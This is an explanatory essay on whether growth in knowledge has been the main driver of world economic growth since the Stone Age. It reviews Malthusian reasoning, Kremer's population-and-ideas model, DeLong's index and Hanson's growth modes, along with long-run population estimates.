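# Has the growth of knowledge been the main driver of economic growth throughout human history?

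## The claim and how growth is measured across human history

Economic growth is a lasting increase in what people produce. The best-known growth is recent. *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006), a history of the world economy, puts living standards in today's richest countries at 10 to 20 times the world average in 1800. But total output, which is population times income per person, had been growing since long before that. Clark's rough figures put the world's population at 7 million in 10,000 BC and 770 million in 1750. Since all of these people had to eat, the world economy must have grown about a hundredfold between those dates even if nobody became richer. Economists, archaeologists and historians disagree about what made this possible. One candidate is knowledge, meaning any reusable information about how to get more from the world, such as when to sow barley or how to design a power station.

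The economist Robin Hanson attributes nearly all growth to knowledge. "We owe pretty much everything that we are and have to innovation," he wrote in October 2022 in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. By innovation he means our ancestors' efforts, "intentional or not", to improve what they did, so finding a better knot by accident would count, and so would copying it. Most innovations are small, and because so many arrive independently, they add up to a fairly steady rate of growth. Hanson attributes the few jumps in that rate to "meta-innovation", meaning improvement in how people try things out and spread what works. On this view, farming and industry are faster phases of a process already under way among the first foragers. Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, also sees one long acceleration since the Stone Age, but he makes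 a weaker claim about knowledge. He lists science and technology as one of several drivers that strengthen one another, along with investment, infrastructure, communications, market size and institutions.

The opposing view is that knowledge became the main driver of growth only in the last few centuries. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change* that technology had "not really been a major factor" in growth before the Industrial Revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain, and that better markets and institutions had mattered more. Other writers attribute earlier growth mainly to new land, a more favorable climate or biological evolution.

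Some of this disagreement is probably about what to count as growth. Hanson explains the growth of the whole human economy, which was mostly population growth, while Mokyr explains the temporary periods in which particular societies prospered.

### Why economists count people

Income per person is a poor measure of progress before about 1800, for a reason that goes back to Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population. Dietrich Vollrath, an economist quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, reduces the idea to two conditions. Living standards fall as population rises, because some resource (usually farmland) is fixed, and population grows faster when living standards are higher. An economy that meets both conditions is called Malthusian.

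Suppose that farmers in a valley adopt a better plough. The harvest grows, families eat well, and more of their children survive. A generation or two later, the same fields have to support more people, each with a smaller plot, and the harvest per person falls until births and deaths balance. The valley ends up with more people, who are about as well off as their great-grandparents were. If techniques keep improving at a constant rate, population also grows at a constant rate and wages do not rise, as VoxEU's *Taking Malthus Seriously* explains.

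*The Malthusian Trap* points out that "Malthusian" describes a relationship between population and income, not a particular standard of living, so people in a Malthusian economy need not be starving. Clark thinks most societies before 1800 lived well above bare subsistence, because every one of them with good enough records had some custom that limited births. Income could also drift. In England, income per person rose by 27% between 1250 and 1650, which is very little over four hundred years.

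A flat line for income is therefore weak evidence that people had stopped learning. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on the work of Mokyr and his fellow laureates, charts income per person in Sweden and Britain from 1300 to 1700. Income barely rises, although the printing press was invented in this period. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong argues that human capability was rising all along, but the gains supported a larger population instead of raising incomes. That seems right for the world as a whole, but not for every country. Clark plots England's output per person against its land per person for each decade from the 1240s to the 1590s, a period in which plague cut the population to around a third of its peak, and finds that a single curve fits all the points. On that evidence, English techniques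 did not improve for three and a half centuries, so population growth was not hiding any progress.

Growth rates this slow are easier to picture as doubling times, which are found by dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the yearly rate. A population that grows by 0.07% a year doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.0007 years, or about 1,000. DeLong's *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus* puts world population growth in the age of bronze and iron (3000 BC to 1500) at 8% a century, which means a doubling every 900 years. At 2% a year, a typical modern rate for income per person, the doubling time is 35 years. The economist Paul Romer, quoted by Crawford, projected that modern rate backwards from an income of $40,000 in the year 2000. If income had grown by 2% a year for the preceding thousand years, the average person in the year 1000 would have had a hundredth of a cent a year to live on. No one could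 live on that, so growth in income must have sped up at some point, however bad the ancient data are.

Economists can estimate technical progress from population in more than one way. Clark multiplies the rate of population growth by land's share of total income, which he takes to be about a quarter. He estimates that the world's techniques improved by only 24% in total between AD 1 and 1750. DeLong instead builds an index of useful ideas by multiplying average income by the square root of population. If population doubles and average income stays the same, Clark's method gives a 19% improvement and DeLong's gives 41%. DeLong is not firmly committed to the square root and asks whether anyone has a better idea. The same periods come out as slow or fast under both methods, but the methods are much less useful for measuring how much people had learned.

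A worse problem is that population depends on much besides knowledge. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) models Malthus's logic with a single term for the level of technology, which covers soil quality, climate and the share of land fit for crops as well as farming methods. Clark's "technology" even includes laws that define property better. A run of warm summers would look the same in population data as a better plough. New territory distorts the measure further, because both methods assume a fixed stock of land, and people who settle an empty continent can multiply for centuries with the tools they brought.

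Critics have also attacked the Malthusian model itself. Rafael Guthmann sees no tendency for incomes in the historical record to settle at a subsistence level. DeLong, in *Hoisted from the Archives*, replied with a simulation in which techniques improved by 5% a century, population grew by 1% a year whenever living standards stood 40% above subsistence, and random shocks stood in for plagues and good harvests. Living standards rose for five hundred years, crashed into a dark age, and then changed little for another four hundred. Long swings in income are thus compatible with Malthus. But if incomes in a Malthusian economy can drift for that long, population reliably indicates the level of techniques only over spans of about a thousand years.

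After 1800, population growth is no longer a reliable measure of economic growth, because output began to grow faster than people could multiply, and families in the industrial countries later started having fewer children. Measuring growth from then on also requires income per person.

### What counts as knowledge

Whether knowledge has been the main driver of growth depends partly on how broadly it is defined. In a narrow sense, it means facts and techniques that people understand and can deliberately pass on. The Nobel background paper explains that Mokyr divides this "useful knowledge" into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about why something works, while prescriptive knowledge consists of recipes, drawings and instructions for making it work. Before the Industrial Revolution, innovators relied mostly on recipes. Because they didn't know why the recipes worked, they found it hard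 to improve them or to recognize hopeless projects, such as perpetual motion. The paper gives a later example from the nineteenth century, when the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far fewer mothers died in childbirth when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and his idea might have had an impact sooner if he had been able to.

A broader sense of "knowledge" includes habits that people copy without understanding them and, more controversially, improved seeds and livestock. Hanson takes this broad view in *The Growth Groove Game*, where he suggests that domesticated plants and animals "directly embodied key innovations", and that these were worth more than better arrows or shoes because a new seed could open up whole territories. There is a good case for this view, because improved wheat works much as a written recipe does. A farmer who receives it gets a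 bigger harvest, and can multiply the seed and share it without having any less. However, the plant could have improved without anyone knowing what had changed in it. A biologist would call that change evolution and see no need to call it knowledge as well.

A very broad or very narrow definition of knowledge settles the argument in advance. In a 2022 post, Hanson treats natural selection as the first source of innovation and cites the growth of animal brains over half a billion years as an example. If any inherited improvement counts as innovation, human genetic evolution is no longer a rival explanation, and it is hard to say what evidence could count against the claim. If only techniques that people can explain count as knowledge, then knowledge can hardly have mattered before the 1600s. Between those extremes, how to classify crops and livestock probably matters most, because so much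 of the population growth between 10,000 BC and 1750 was among farmers.

### What "main driver" can mean

The phrase "dominant driver" is also ambiguous. It may mean the largest contributor to the increase in output. To find that contributor, people divide the increase among extra land, extra workers, extra equipment and better methods.

They may mean instead the factor whose scarcity set the pace. Crawford's history of the threshing machine, which breaks open the husks of wheat to free the grain, shows how far apart these can be. The idea was not hard to have. Europeans had used water mills to grind flour since antiquity, and English royal documents mention a threshing machine as early as 1636. Yet working machines came only in the late 1700s, and wide adoption only in the mid-1800s. Would-be makers lacked precise metal parts, skilled mechanics, investors and any cheap way to ship a delicate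 machine. Better methods would get the credit in an account of what threshing machines did for farm output, but for most of those two centuries the missing ingredients were capital, transport and trained hands. (Training is knowledge as well, of a sort that does not travel on paper, so even this case is not clean.)

The "main driver" could also mean whatever changed when growth sped up. A factor that stayed large and steady for ten thousand years would explain none of the acceleration. Hanson proposes testing whether the timing fits. Writing cannot have started farming, because the earliest known writing appeared well after the earliest farms. Anyone who credits writing with the Industrial Revolution has to explain why it did so little for growth rates in the centuries before 1800. Hanson suggests that growth sped up because of changes in how fast innovations spread.

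These questions can have different answers within the same era. In the first millennia of farming, new crops might well have accounted for the most growth, while a shortage of good land held growth back and a change of climate started it.

Even if the growth of knowledge proved to be the main driver of economic growth, the deeper cause might remain unexplained. Douglass North and Robert Thomas wrote in 1973 that innovation, education and capital accumulation "are not causes of growth; they are growth". Building on this view, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, call these factors proximate causes and argue that the fundamental cause is institutions, the rules that shape people's incentives. Without property rights, for instance, people have little incentive to invest or adopt more efficient techniques. North, in *Some Fundamental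 Puzzles in Economic History/Development*, also described technology and capital as the superficial aspects of growth.

This objection to the knowledge claim is weaker than it looks. If institutions raise output by leading people to invent, teach and copy, then institutions are the underlying cause, knowledge is the immediate one, and both claims can be true. The claims conflict only where institutions raise output in another way, such as by moving land and labour to better uses with techniques that everybody already has. Acemoglu and colleagues also mainly ask why some countries are poorer than others. A technique open to everyone cannot explain a gap between two neighbours, though it may explain why the world as a whole grew. Clark doubts that a lack of good institutions held back growth. Medieval England had secure property and a central government that took less than 1% of national income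 in tax, yet its techniques hardly advanced.

### The rival drivers

Seven other candidates come up repeatedly:

- New land: people who spread into empty country can multiply without learning anything new.
- Human genetic evolution: selection changes people's abilities or inclinations, as Clark suspects it may have done in England before 1800.
- Climate: the Holocene, the warm and stable period of about the last 11,700 years, made farming a workable way to live.
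- Capital: each worker has more tools, buildings and animals to work with.
- Trade: regions specialise and exchange using techniques they already know, which economists call Smithian growth.
- Energy: animals, wind, water and later coal and oil do work that human muscle used to do.
- Institutions: better rules and more secure property put existing resources to better use.

DeLong dismisses capital as a long-run driver because the world's stock of it has stayed at about three years' output since shortly after the invention of agriculture. Mokyr argues more generally against capital, trade and institutions in his Nobel lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026). He says all three are subject to the "curse of concavity", or diminishing returns. The first trade route between two regions brings large gains and the tenth brings small ones, so an economy that depends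 on these sources alone must eventually slow down. This argument is strong for growth that continues indefinitely but much weaker for the distant past. At 0.07% a year, a millennium of growth amounts to one doubling, and a few new trade routes and a long peace could supply a fair part of that before diminishing returns set in.

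## Theory: models in which new ideas set the pace of growth

Mokyr argues that the benefits of capital and trade run out. To argue that ideas are different, economists need to explain where new ideas come from, and the best-known explanation is that more people produce more ideas. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined Malthus's assumption that technology limits the size of the population with the assumption that the size of the population determines how fast technology improves. Growth is then self-reinforcing, because better technology supports a larger population, which improves technology faster.

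### Kremer's model

Kremer begins with a formula for total output:

Y = A p^a T^(1−a)

A is the level of technology, p is population and T is the amount of land. The exponents a and 1−a lie between 0 and 1 and show how strongly output responds to extra people and extra land. If a is two-thirds, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by about a fifth. Doubling the level of technology doubles output.

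Income per person, y, is output divided by population, which works out as A(T/p)^(1−a). In a Malthusian economy y keeps returning to the same level, so Kremer treats it as a constant. Rearranging gives the population that a given technology can support:

p = T (A/y)^(1/(1−a))

The exponent 1−a is also land's share of total income. Kremer suggests a third, which he thinks is on the high side, because landlords who take a share of the crop usually take less than half, and even very poor economies do some work besides farming. The power in the formula is then 3. If techniques become twice as productive, the same land eventually supports eight times as many people at the old standard of living. The number more than doubles because the extra people work too. Population's growth rate is therefore three times that of technology.

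So far, the model does not depend on why technology improves. Kremer next assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. If g is inventiveness per person, technology grows at the rate gp. Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is gp/(1−a), which doubles when the population doubles.

This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the population would become infinite 2,000 years after the start. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and concluded that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumed that they were joking. Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

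In these models, a larger population speeds up progress only because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives the example of computer chips in *Growth and Ideas*. A company that wants to double its output needs a second factory, with its own workers and materials, but it can use the same chip design in both. If an invention helped only the household that came up with it, twice as many households would make twice as many inventions, but each household would benefit from one no more often than before, and technology would grow no faster in a larger population.

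Nonrival ideas still have to spread, and Kremer allows this to take a very long time, which is why his model is about the world and not individual countries. He points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because it could use techniques invented elsewhere. Peoples separated by oceans can rely only on their own inventors, and Kremer later uses this to compare continents.

He also considers the possibility that poor people invent less, which might explain why populous countries such as China and India had produced so little research. Population growth would then make each person less inventive by lowering income, though there would be more potential inventors. But if land's share of income is a third, crowding would slow total progress only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In the long run the problem disappears, since in a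 Malthusian world population grows because techniques have improved, and income stays the same.

### How much growth is left for ideas to explain

Kremer puts world population growth at 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1. On his assumptions, technology grew a third as fast, or about 0.012% a year. At that rate, techniques take more than 5,500 years to double in productivity, and they become about three and a half times as productive over the whole ten thousand years. This calculation uses Clark's method, with a larger share for land.

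This attributes all of the growth to ideas only because it holds land fixed. In the formula for p, doubling the land doubles the population even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a population doubles ten times, roughly a thousandfold increase, while settled land doubles twice. Ideas then account for only eight of the ten doublings. If land's share is a third, techniques must have improved about sixfold instead of tenfold.

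The effects of land and ideas are hard to separate because people often needed new techniques to settle new land, such as warm clothing for the Arctic or drainage for a marsh. In Kremer's model, settlers also add to the number of potential inventors, so two doublings of land would speed up some of the other eight. Kremer suggests that new land and biological evolution may have added to early population growth in ways his model leaves out.

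In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the model probably overstates the role of innovation before modern times. He thinks growth in the farming era came mainly from converting land to fields, the spread and further evolution of crops and animals, the accumulation of farm capital such as draft animals, and piecemeal improvements in technique. His main example is China between AD 200 and 1800. Much of its growth seems to have come from early-ripening rice from Champa (in present-day Vietnam), American crops, terracing hillsides, turning marshes into paddies, and better markets. New machines and farming methods seem to have mattered less. Garfinkel says his reading on the history of agriculture is shallow, and he is recalling the Chinese case from a single book.

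Even so, the Chinese example fits Kremer's equation badly. American crops reached China because Columbus had crossed the Atlantic, which had little to do with how many potential inventors were alive. The example does not show that knowledge was unimportant, because a new variety of rice and skill in building terraces both count as knowledge on the broad definition. Garfinkel's objection therefore weakens the claim that population set the pace of growth more than the claim that knowledge drove it.

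### Whether ideas get harder to find

Kremer's equation for technology contains another strong assumption. If each person raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is, then past discoveries must make later ones easier by exactly the right amount. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses a more general version:

new ideas per period = δ L^λ A^φ

L is the number of people looking for ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If it is below 1, doubling the number of people looking less than doubles the number of new ideas, because some people find the same ones. The exponent φ describes the effect of past ideas, which help people find new ones if φ is positive and make new ones harder to find if φ is negative, because people have already had the easy ideas. Kremer's simplest model is the case in which λ and φ both equal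 1.

Growth can still accelerate if φ is lower. Kremer considers the case where φ is 0, so each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to population raised to the power of two-thirds. A population eight times as large grows four times as fast, compared with eight times as fast in the simple model.

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates only if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. The threshold comes from the cube in his formula, which means that population grows three times as fast as technology in a Malthusian world where land's share is a third. If steady technological progress also requires the number of inventors to grow three times as fast as technology, population growth supplies exactly enough of them, and growth is exponential rather than accelerating. If ideas become harder to find even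 faster, growth slows. Jones shows that the same condition determines whether an industrial revolution ever happens. If ideas are too hard to find, technology can improve forever and the population can grow without limit, but nobody gets permanently richer.

The path of growth in these models depends on a number that nobody can observe for most of history. Garfinkel found that the model might no longer imply hyperbolic growth if he estimated a key parameter from more recent data. Kremer estimated φ at two-fifths, but partly by assuming that population growth had been proportional to population in the past, so his estimate is not independent evidence of acceleration. Modern research suggests that new ideas do get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity in raising seed yields falls by about 5% a year, so plant breeders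 need twice as much research every 14 years to keep up the same pace of improvement. But the first farmers had hardly begun to look for improvements, so I would not put much weight on modern estimates of φ for the Stone Age.

Jones also used his model to ask why people now find so many more ideas than they used to. In his simulation, the number of new ideas a year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population growth multiplies the number by 108, the use of past ideas to find new ones multiplies it by 4, and better property rights multiply it by 245. By property rights he means the share of output that goes to inventors, whether through patents, prizes or patrons. Without the twentieth-century improvement in property rights, the simulated Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later.

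Jones got the factor of 245 by choosing, for each period, whatever value made the simulated population match the historical estimates, not from laws or court records. The figure could therefore just as well reflect science, schooling or anything else that made people more inventive. To match slow population growth, Jones also has to set invention to zero from 500 BC to AD 600. Yet the writer Vaclav Smil, cited by Garfinkel, considers China in the last two centuries BC the most inventive society before nineteenth-century Britain.

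Still, population size explains less than half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) even in a model that gives it a central role, which suggests that other things mattered too. Garfinkel makes a similar point with a thought experiment, which he admits is a little unfair to Kremer. He imagines a world of foragers in 10,000 BC with as many people as the world has today. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, Kremer's theory implies that these foragers would soon be innovating faster than we are. That is hard to believe of people without writing, cities or laboratories. DeLong, in *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, also thinks that something besides population size held back progress before 1500. He blames oligarchy, because elites gained more from exploiting other people than from investing in growth.

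### Population pressure

More people might also speed up progress by making it necessary. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that people adopt new techniques when there are too many of them to live by the old ones. Foragers, for example, may know that seeds sprout but not plant any until wild food runs short. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee combined this idea with Malthus's. In the combined model, better techniques allow the population to grow, the larger population forces people to adopt still better techniques, and growth accelerates much as in Kremer's model.

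In Kremer's theory, growth is limited by the supply of new ideas, and a larger population produces more of them. In Boserup's, people may have known about a better method for centuries but had no reason to use it until land became crowded. Growth accounting would credit better methods in both cases, but in Boserup's case crowding set the pace. Kremer's theory predicts the fastest progress where the most people are in contact with one another, while Boserup's predicts it where there are the most people for a given area of land.

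Kremer objects that if hardship drives invention, people should have invented less as they became richer, but income and the pace of technical change have risen together. This objection is strong for the last two centuries but much weaker for earlier periods, when income hardly rose. Crowding is also most plausible as a motive for invention in those earlier periods.

### The escape from Malthusian conditions

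If population growth absorbed every improvement in technology, income per person would never rise in the long run. In Kremer's model it eventually rises because population can grow only so fast. In his data, world population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. If land's share of income is one third, income per person rises even at that rate of population growth, provided technology improves by more than about 0.7% a year. Kremer then assumes that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, which keeps the population in the model from becoming infinite.

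Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model explains the fall in births by parents' choices. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) describes the stages of such models. In the Malthusian stage, growth is slow and income is steady. Growth then speeds up and incomes begin to rise, but population growth still rises with income. In the modern stage, technology keeps advancing, but higher incomes now go with slower population growth. Parents have come to prefer having fewer children and investing more in each, and better-educated children in turn speed up technical progress. In these models, knowledge still ends the Malthusian age, but it works partly through schooling and family size.

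Koppl and colleagues think the takeoff can be explained without schooling or deliberate research. In their model, people tinker with the goods they already have, and each combination of goods has a small, fixed chance of yielding a useful new one. Someone made an aeroplane, for example, by putting an engine on a glider. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 210 sets of four, while twenty make 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four. The number of goods barely grows for thousands of years, because there is little to combine, and then rises very rapidly. Koppl and colleagues conclude that an industrial revolution was bound to happen eventually, and that it was largely an accident that it happened in England.

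The model allows for rulers who discourage invention. In a story by the Roman writer Petronius, a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed so that gold will keep its value. Such behaviour lowers the chance that a combination succeeds, but in the model any fixed chance above zero is enough for an eventual takeoff.

That certainty comes from the model's equation, which assumes only net additions to the stock of goods, so people never lose more techniques than they gain. Kremer notes that if techniques can be forgotten, a small enough population may stagnate or even die out, though he doubts this matters much for the world as a whole. The model also explains less of the past than its fit to the data suggests, because Koppl and colleagues take population from historical estimates instead of deriving it, and before 1800 most growth in output was population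 growth.

A bigger problem is that the model doesn't fit recent history. When sets of four dominate, it behaves like Jones's equation with φ equal to 4, a case Kremer had already considered in 1993. Each doubling of technology would then make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. People may well invent things by combining existing ones, but something must limit how many of the possible combinations they can try, and an obvious candidate is the number of people available to try them.

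### DeLong's index and the problem of circularity

All of these models need a figure for the level of technology, and nobody has one that goes back to the Stone Age. DeLong tries to supply one with his index of useful ideas, which is average income multiplied by the square root of population. He chose the square root as a compromise between using income alone and using total output. Income alone would understate technology because more people make resources scarcer, but total output would overstate it because each extra person also works and thinks. Using the square root is the same as setting land's share at a half in Kremer's formula.

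DeLong gives these growth rates for the index, from which the doubling times follow:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 8000 to 3000 BC | 0.005% | 13,800 |
| 3000 to 1000 BC | 0.030% | 2,300 |
| 1000 BC to AD 150 | 0.060% | 1,150 |
| 150 to 800 | 0.007% | 9,900 |
| 800 to 1500 | 0.056% | 1,230 |
| 1500 to 1770 | 0.17% | 410 |
| 1770 to 1870 | 0.33% | 210 |
| Since 1870 | at least 2.1% | 33 |

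The index rises 16-fold between 8000 BC and 1870 and another 27-fold by 2024. DeLong calls the numbers guesses, and they vary between versions. For example, the rate for 1770 to 1870 is 39% a century here, but DeLong (2026), in *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, gives 80% a century for almost the same period. He adds that the figures are "not just empirically but conceptually shaky".

The conceptual problem is that the index does not measure ideas directly. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, DeLong explained that he adds half of population growth to income growth and calls the result technology growth. When income is flat, measured technology therefore grows at half the rate of population, and population growth made possible by new land counts as growth in ideas. If a plague kills a quarter of the population and income does not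 rise enough to offset the loss, the index falls, even if the survivors know everything they knew before.

Using such an index as evidence that knowledge caused population growth is therefore circular. If technology means whatever allowed the population to rise, then technology explains the rise by definition, whatever the population figures are. The 0.012% a year in Kremer's model has the same problem. It is how fast technology must have grown if new ideas were the only cause of population growth, so it cannot also be evidence that they were.

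Kremer's full model is not entirely circular. Its claim that larger populations grow faster does not follow from the definition of technology, so it could be false, and Kremer tests it against estimates of world population. But even if growth did speed up as the population rose, ideas may not be the reason, because larger populations also have bigger markets and can specialise more. David Roodman, who extended Kremer's work in a report for Open Philanthropy, replied to Garfinkel that economists' "technology" normally includes institutions and culture, which may also improve faster when more societies try different arrangements. That is a fair defence of the model, but such a broad definition makes the model less useful as evidence for knowledge in particular. To separate the effect of ideas from that of other causes, researchers have to measure ideas directly, for example by counting the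 tools a people used or dating the arrival of a new crop.

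## Estimates of world population and output since the Stone Age

Researchers can use population figures to test the role of ideas indirectly, by looking at how the pace of growth changed. If more people produce more ideas, as in Kremer's model, growth should have sped up continuously as population rose. Growth should instead have been roughly steady within each era and jumped between eras if farming and industry were breaks with the past. Researchers have fitted curves for both patterns to the same few dozen numbers, and most of the early numbers are guesses.

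### How the series are made

Researchers usually estimate population in the deep past by multiplying an inhabited area by a density. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey assumed that people in 300,000 BC occupied 85 million square kilometres at a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives a population of about a million. He put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. He later wrote that his treatment of the subject was "not very professional". If a researcher keeps the density fixed, the total can rise only when people spread into new regions, so all the growth is attributed to new land. If the researcher raises the density because tools had improved, some of the growth is attributed to knowledge. The share attributed to knowledge therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about density.

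Most economists rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for population estimates since 10,000 BC. Its authors, Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, put the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. According to Kremer, the totals after 200 BC are sums of regional estimates based mainly on written sources, such as Roman and Chinese censuses. The earlier totals are based on archaeology and anthropology.

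In 1998 DeLong became the first to use these population figures to estimate world output over a million years. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, income per person and population growth had risen together, with each extra percentage point of yearly population growth accompanied by about $1,165 more income per person. DeLong applied the same relationship to earlier population growth to estimate earlier incomes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that a relationship observed while countries were leaving Malthusian conditions also held during the millennia when they lived under those conditions.

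The choice of method can matter a lot over a single millennium. DeLong's method has income per person rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Angus Maddison, the economist whose estimates most later work uses, has it falling from $467 to $453. With McEvedy and Jones's population figures, world output then grew by about 90% on DeLong's incomes and 50% on Maddison's. Over ten thousand years the difference is minor, because population grew more than a hundredfold. DeLong's preferred series also includes a further fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this out because goods improved before 1800 too, and he has no way to say by how much.

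Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced Deevey's figures with two newer ones. John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence that there were about 10,000 people two million years ago, and Kenneth Weiss had estimated half a million for some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman finds problems with both. Genetic evidence covers only the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the population at the time. Weiss's own inputs, 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. The corrected figure would be more than twice McEvedy and Jones's estimate for 10,000 BC, hundreds of thousands of years later. Roodman went back to Deevey's numbers because he thought nobody had obviously improved on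 them.

### Hanson's separate eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a few long eras, each with its own constant doubling time. In the May 2000 version, which he revised again that October, he fits two models to 54 estimates of world output. The simpler model adds up four exponential curves, one for each growth mode. A faster mode starts out too small to notice but eventually dwarfs the slower ones. His preferred model has only three modes but lets the transitions between them be sudden or gradual.

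| Mode | Doubling time, four-curve sum | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred fit | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson has no good interpretation of the mode with a 58-year doubling time. He thinks it is there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. His preferred model therefore combines an old mode x and a new mode y with this formula:

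C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula adds the two modes' outputs. Total output grows at a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. When a is large, total output follows the larger mode, so growth switches quickly from the old pace to the new. When a is close to 0, the old mode slows growth long after the new one has overtaken it. Hanson applies the formula twice, first to foraging and farming and then to the result and industry.

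The best fit has *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth. He attributes the difference to competition, since farmers and foragers wanted the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. "Sharp" here means fast relative to the doubling time. With these values, farming's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, less than three of its doublings. Industry's weight takes only about 430 years, but that is nearly 70 of its doublings.

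The preferred fit also dates the takeover by industry to 2020, and Hanson accepts that this makes it hard to equate the modes with actual farms and factories. If a mode that doubles every 6.3 years overtook farming only in 2020, it would have been tens of billions of times smaller than the farming mode in 1800, or less than one person's output. The 6.3-year figure also implies that the world economy should have doubled about every 13 years in the 2000s and 2010s, but by Roodman's figures it took 19, though part of that gap comes from DeLong's allowance for better goods. Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. The four-curve sum predicted a 35-fold increase and the preferred model a 22-fold one, while the actual increase in his series was 37-fold.

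The foraging figure has a different weakness, in that it adds almost nothing to its starting assumptions. Growth from 10,000 people two million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BC is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. In Deevey's numbers, growth instead speeds up during the Stone Age, with the doubling time falling from 233,000 years before 300,000 BC to 158,000 years after it, and then to about 22,000 years between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Whether foragers had a single steady mode of growth depends on whose guesses one uses.

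Hanson reports average errors of 1.8% and 1.7% for his two models, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favors his models because each has eight adjustable parameters, compared with at most three for a hyperbola.

### One continuous acceleration

Kremer reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same population figures. For 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990, he compared the yearly population growth rate with the population at the start of the period. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, the two would be unrelated. Instead, each extra billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point faster, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as his model predicts. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods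 more weight.

A few fast-growing recent decades strongly influence a regression like this, so Kremer also gives averages for long periods of earlier history. World population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, so it took at least about 95,000 years to double. From 10,000 BC to AD 1 it grew by 0.037% a year and doubled about every 1,900 years. From AD 1 to 1600 it grew by 0.073% a year and doubled about every 950 years.

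When Kremer gives every period equal weight and adds them one at a time, the link between population and growth is statistically significant by 4000 BC. It disappears as the Roman Empire declines, and again around the time of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, when China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million and Europe lost a third of its people. Kremer treats these episodes as shocks that average out in the long run, but someone who believed in separate eras could also treat any spell of unusually fast growth as a shock of this kind.

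To judge such claims, one needs a model of the shocks themselves. Kremer's regression treats the error in each period as separate from the rest, although a plague that kills many potential inventors would also slow growth in later centuries. Roodman's model lets shocks carry forward. In simplified form, it is:

growth rate of output = s Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s is a positive constant, δ allows for depreciation, and B determines whether growth accelerates. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and accelerates if B is any higher. At 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as in Kremer's simplest model. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for the period since 10,000 BC is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by roughly 46%. When he applies the method to population, his estimate is about half of Kremer's 1.03.

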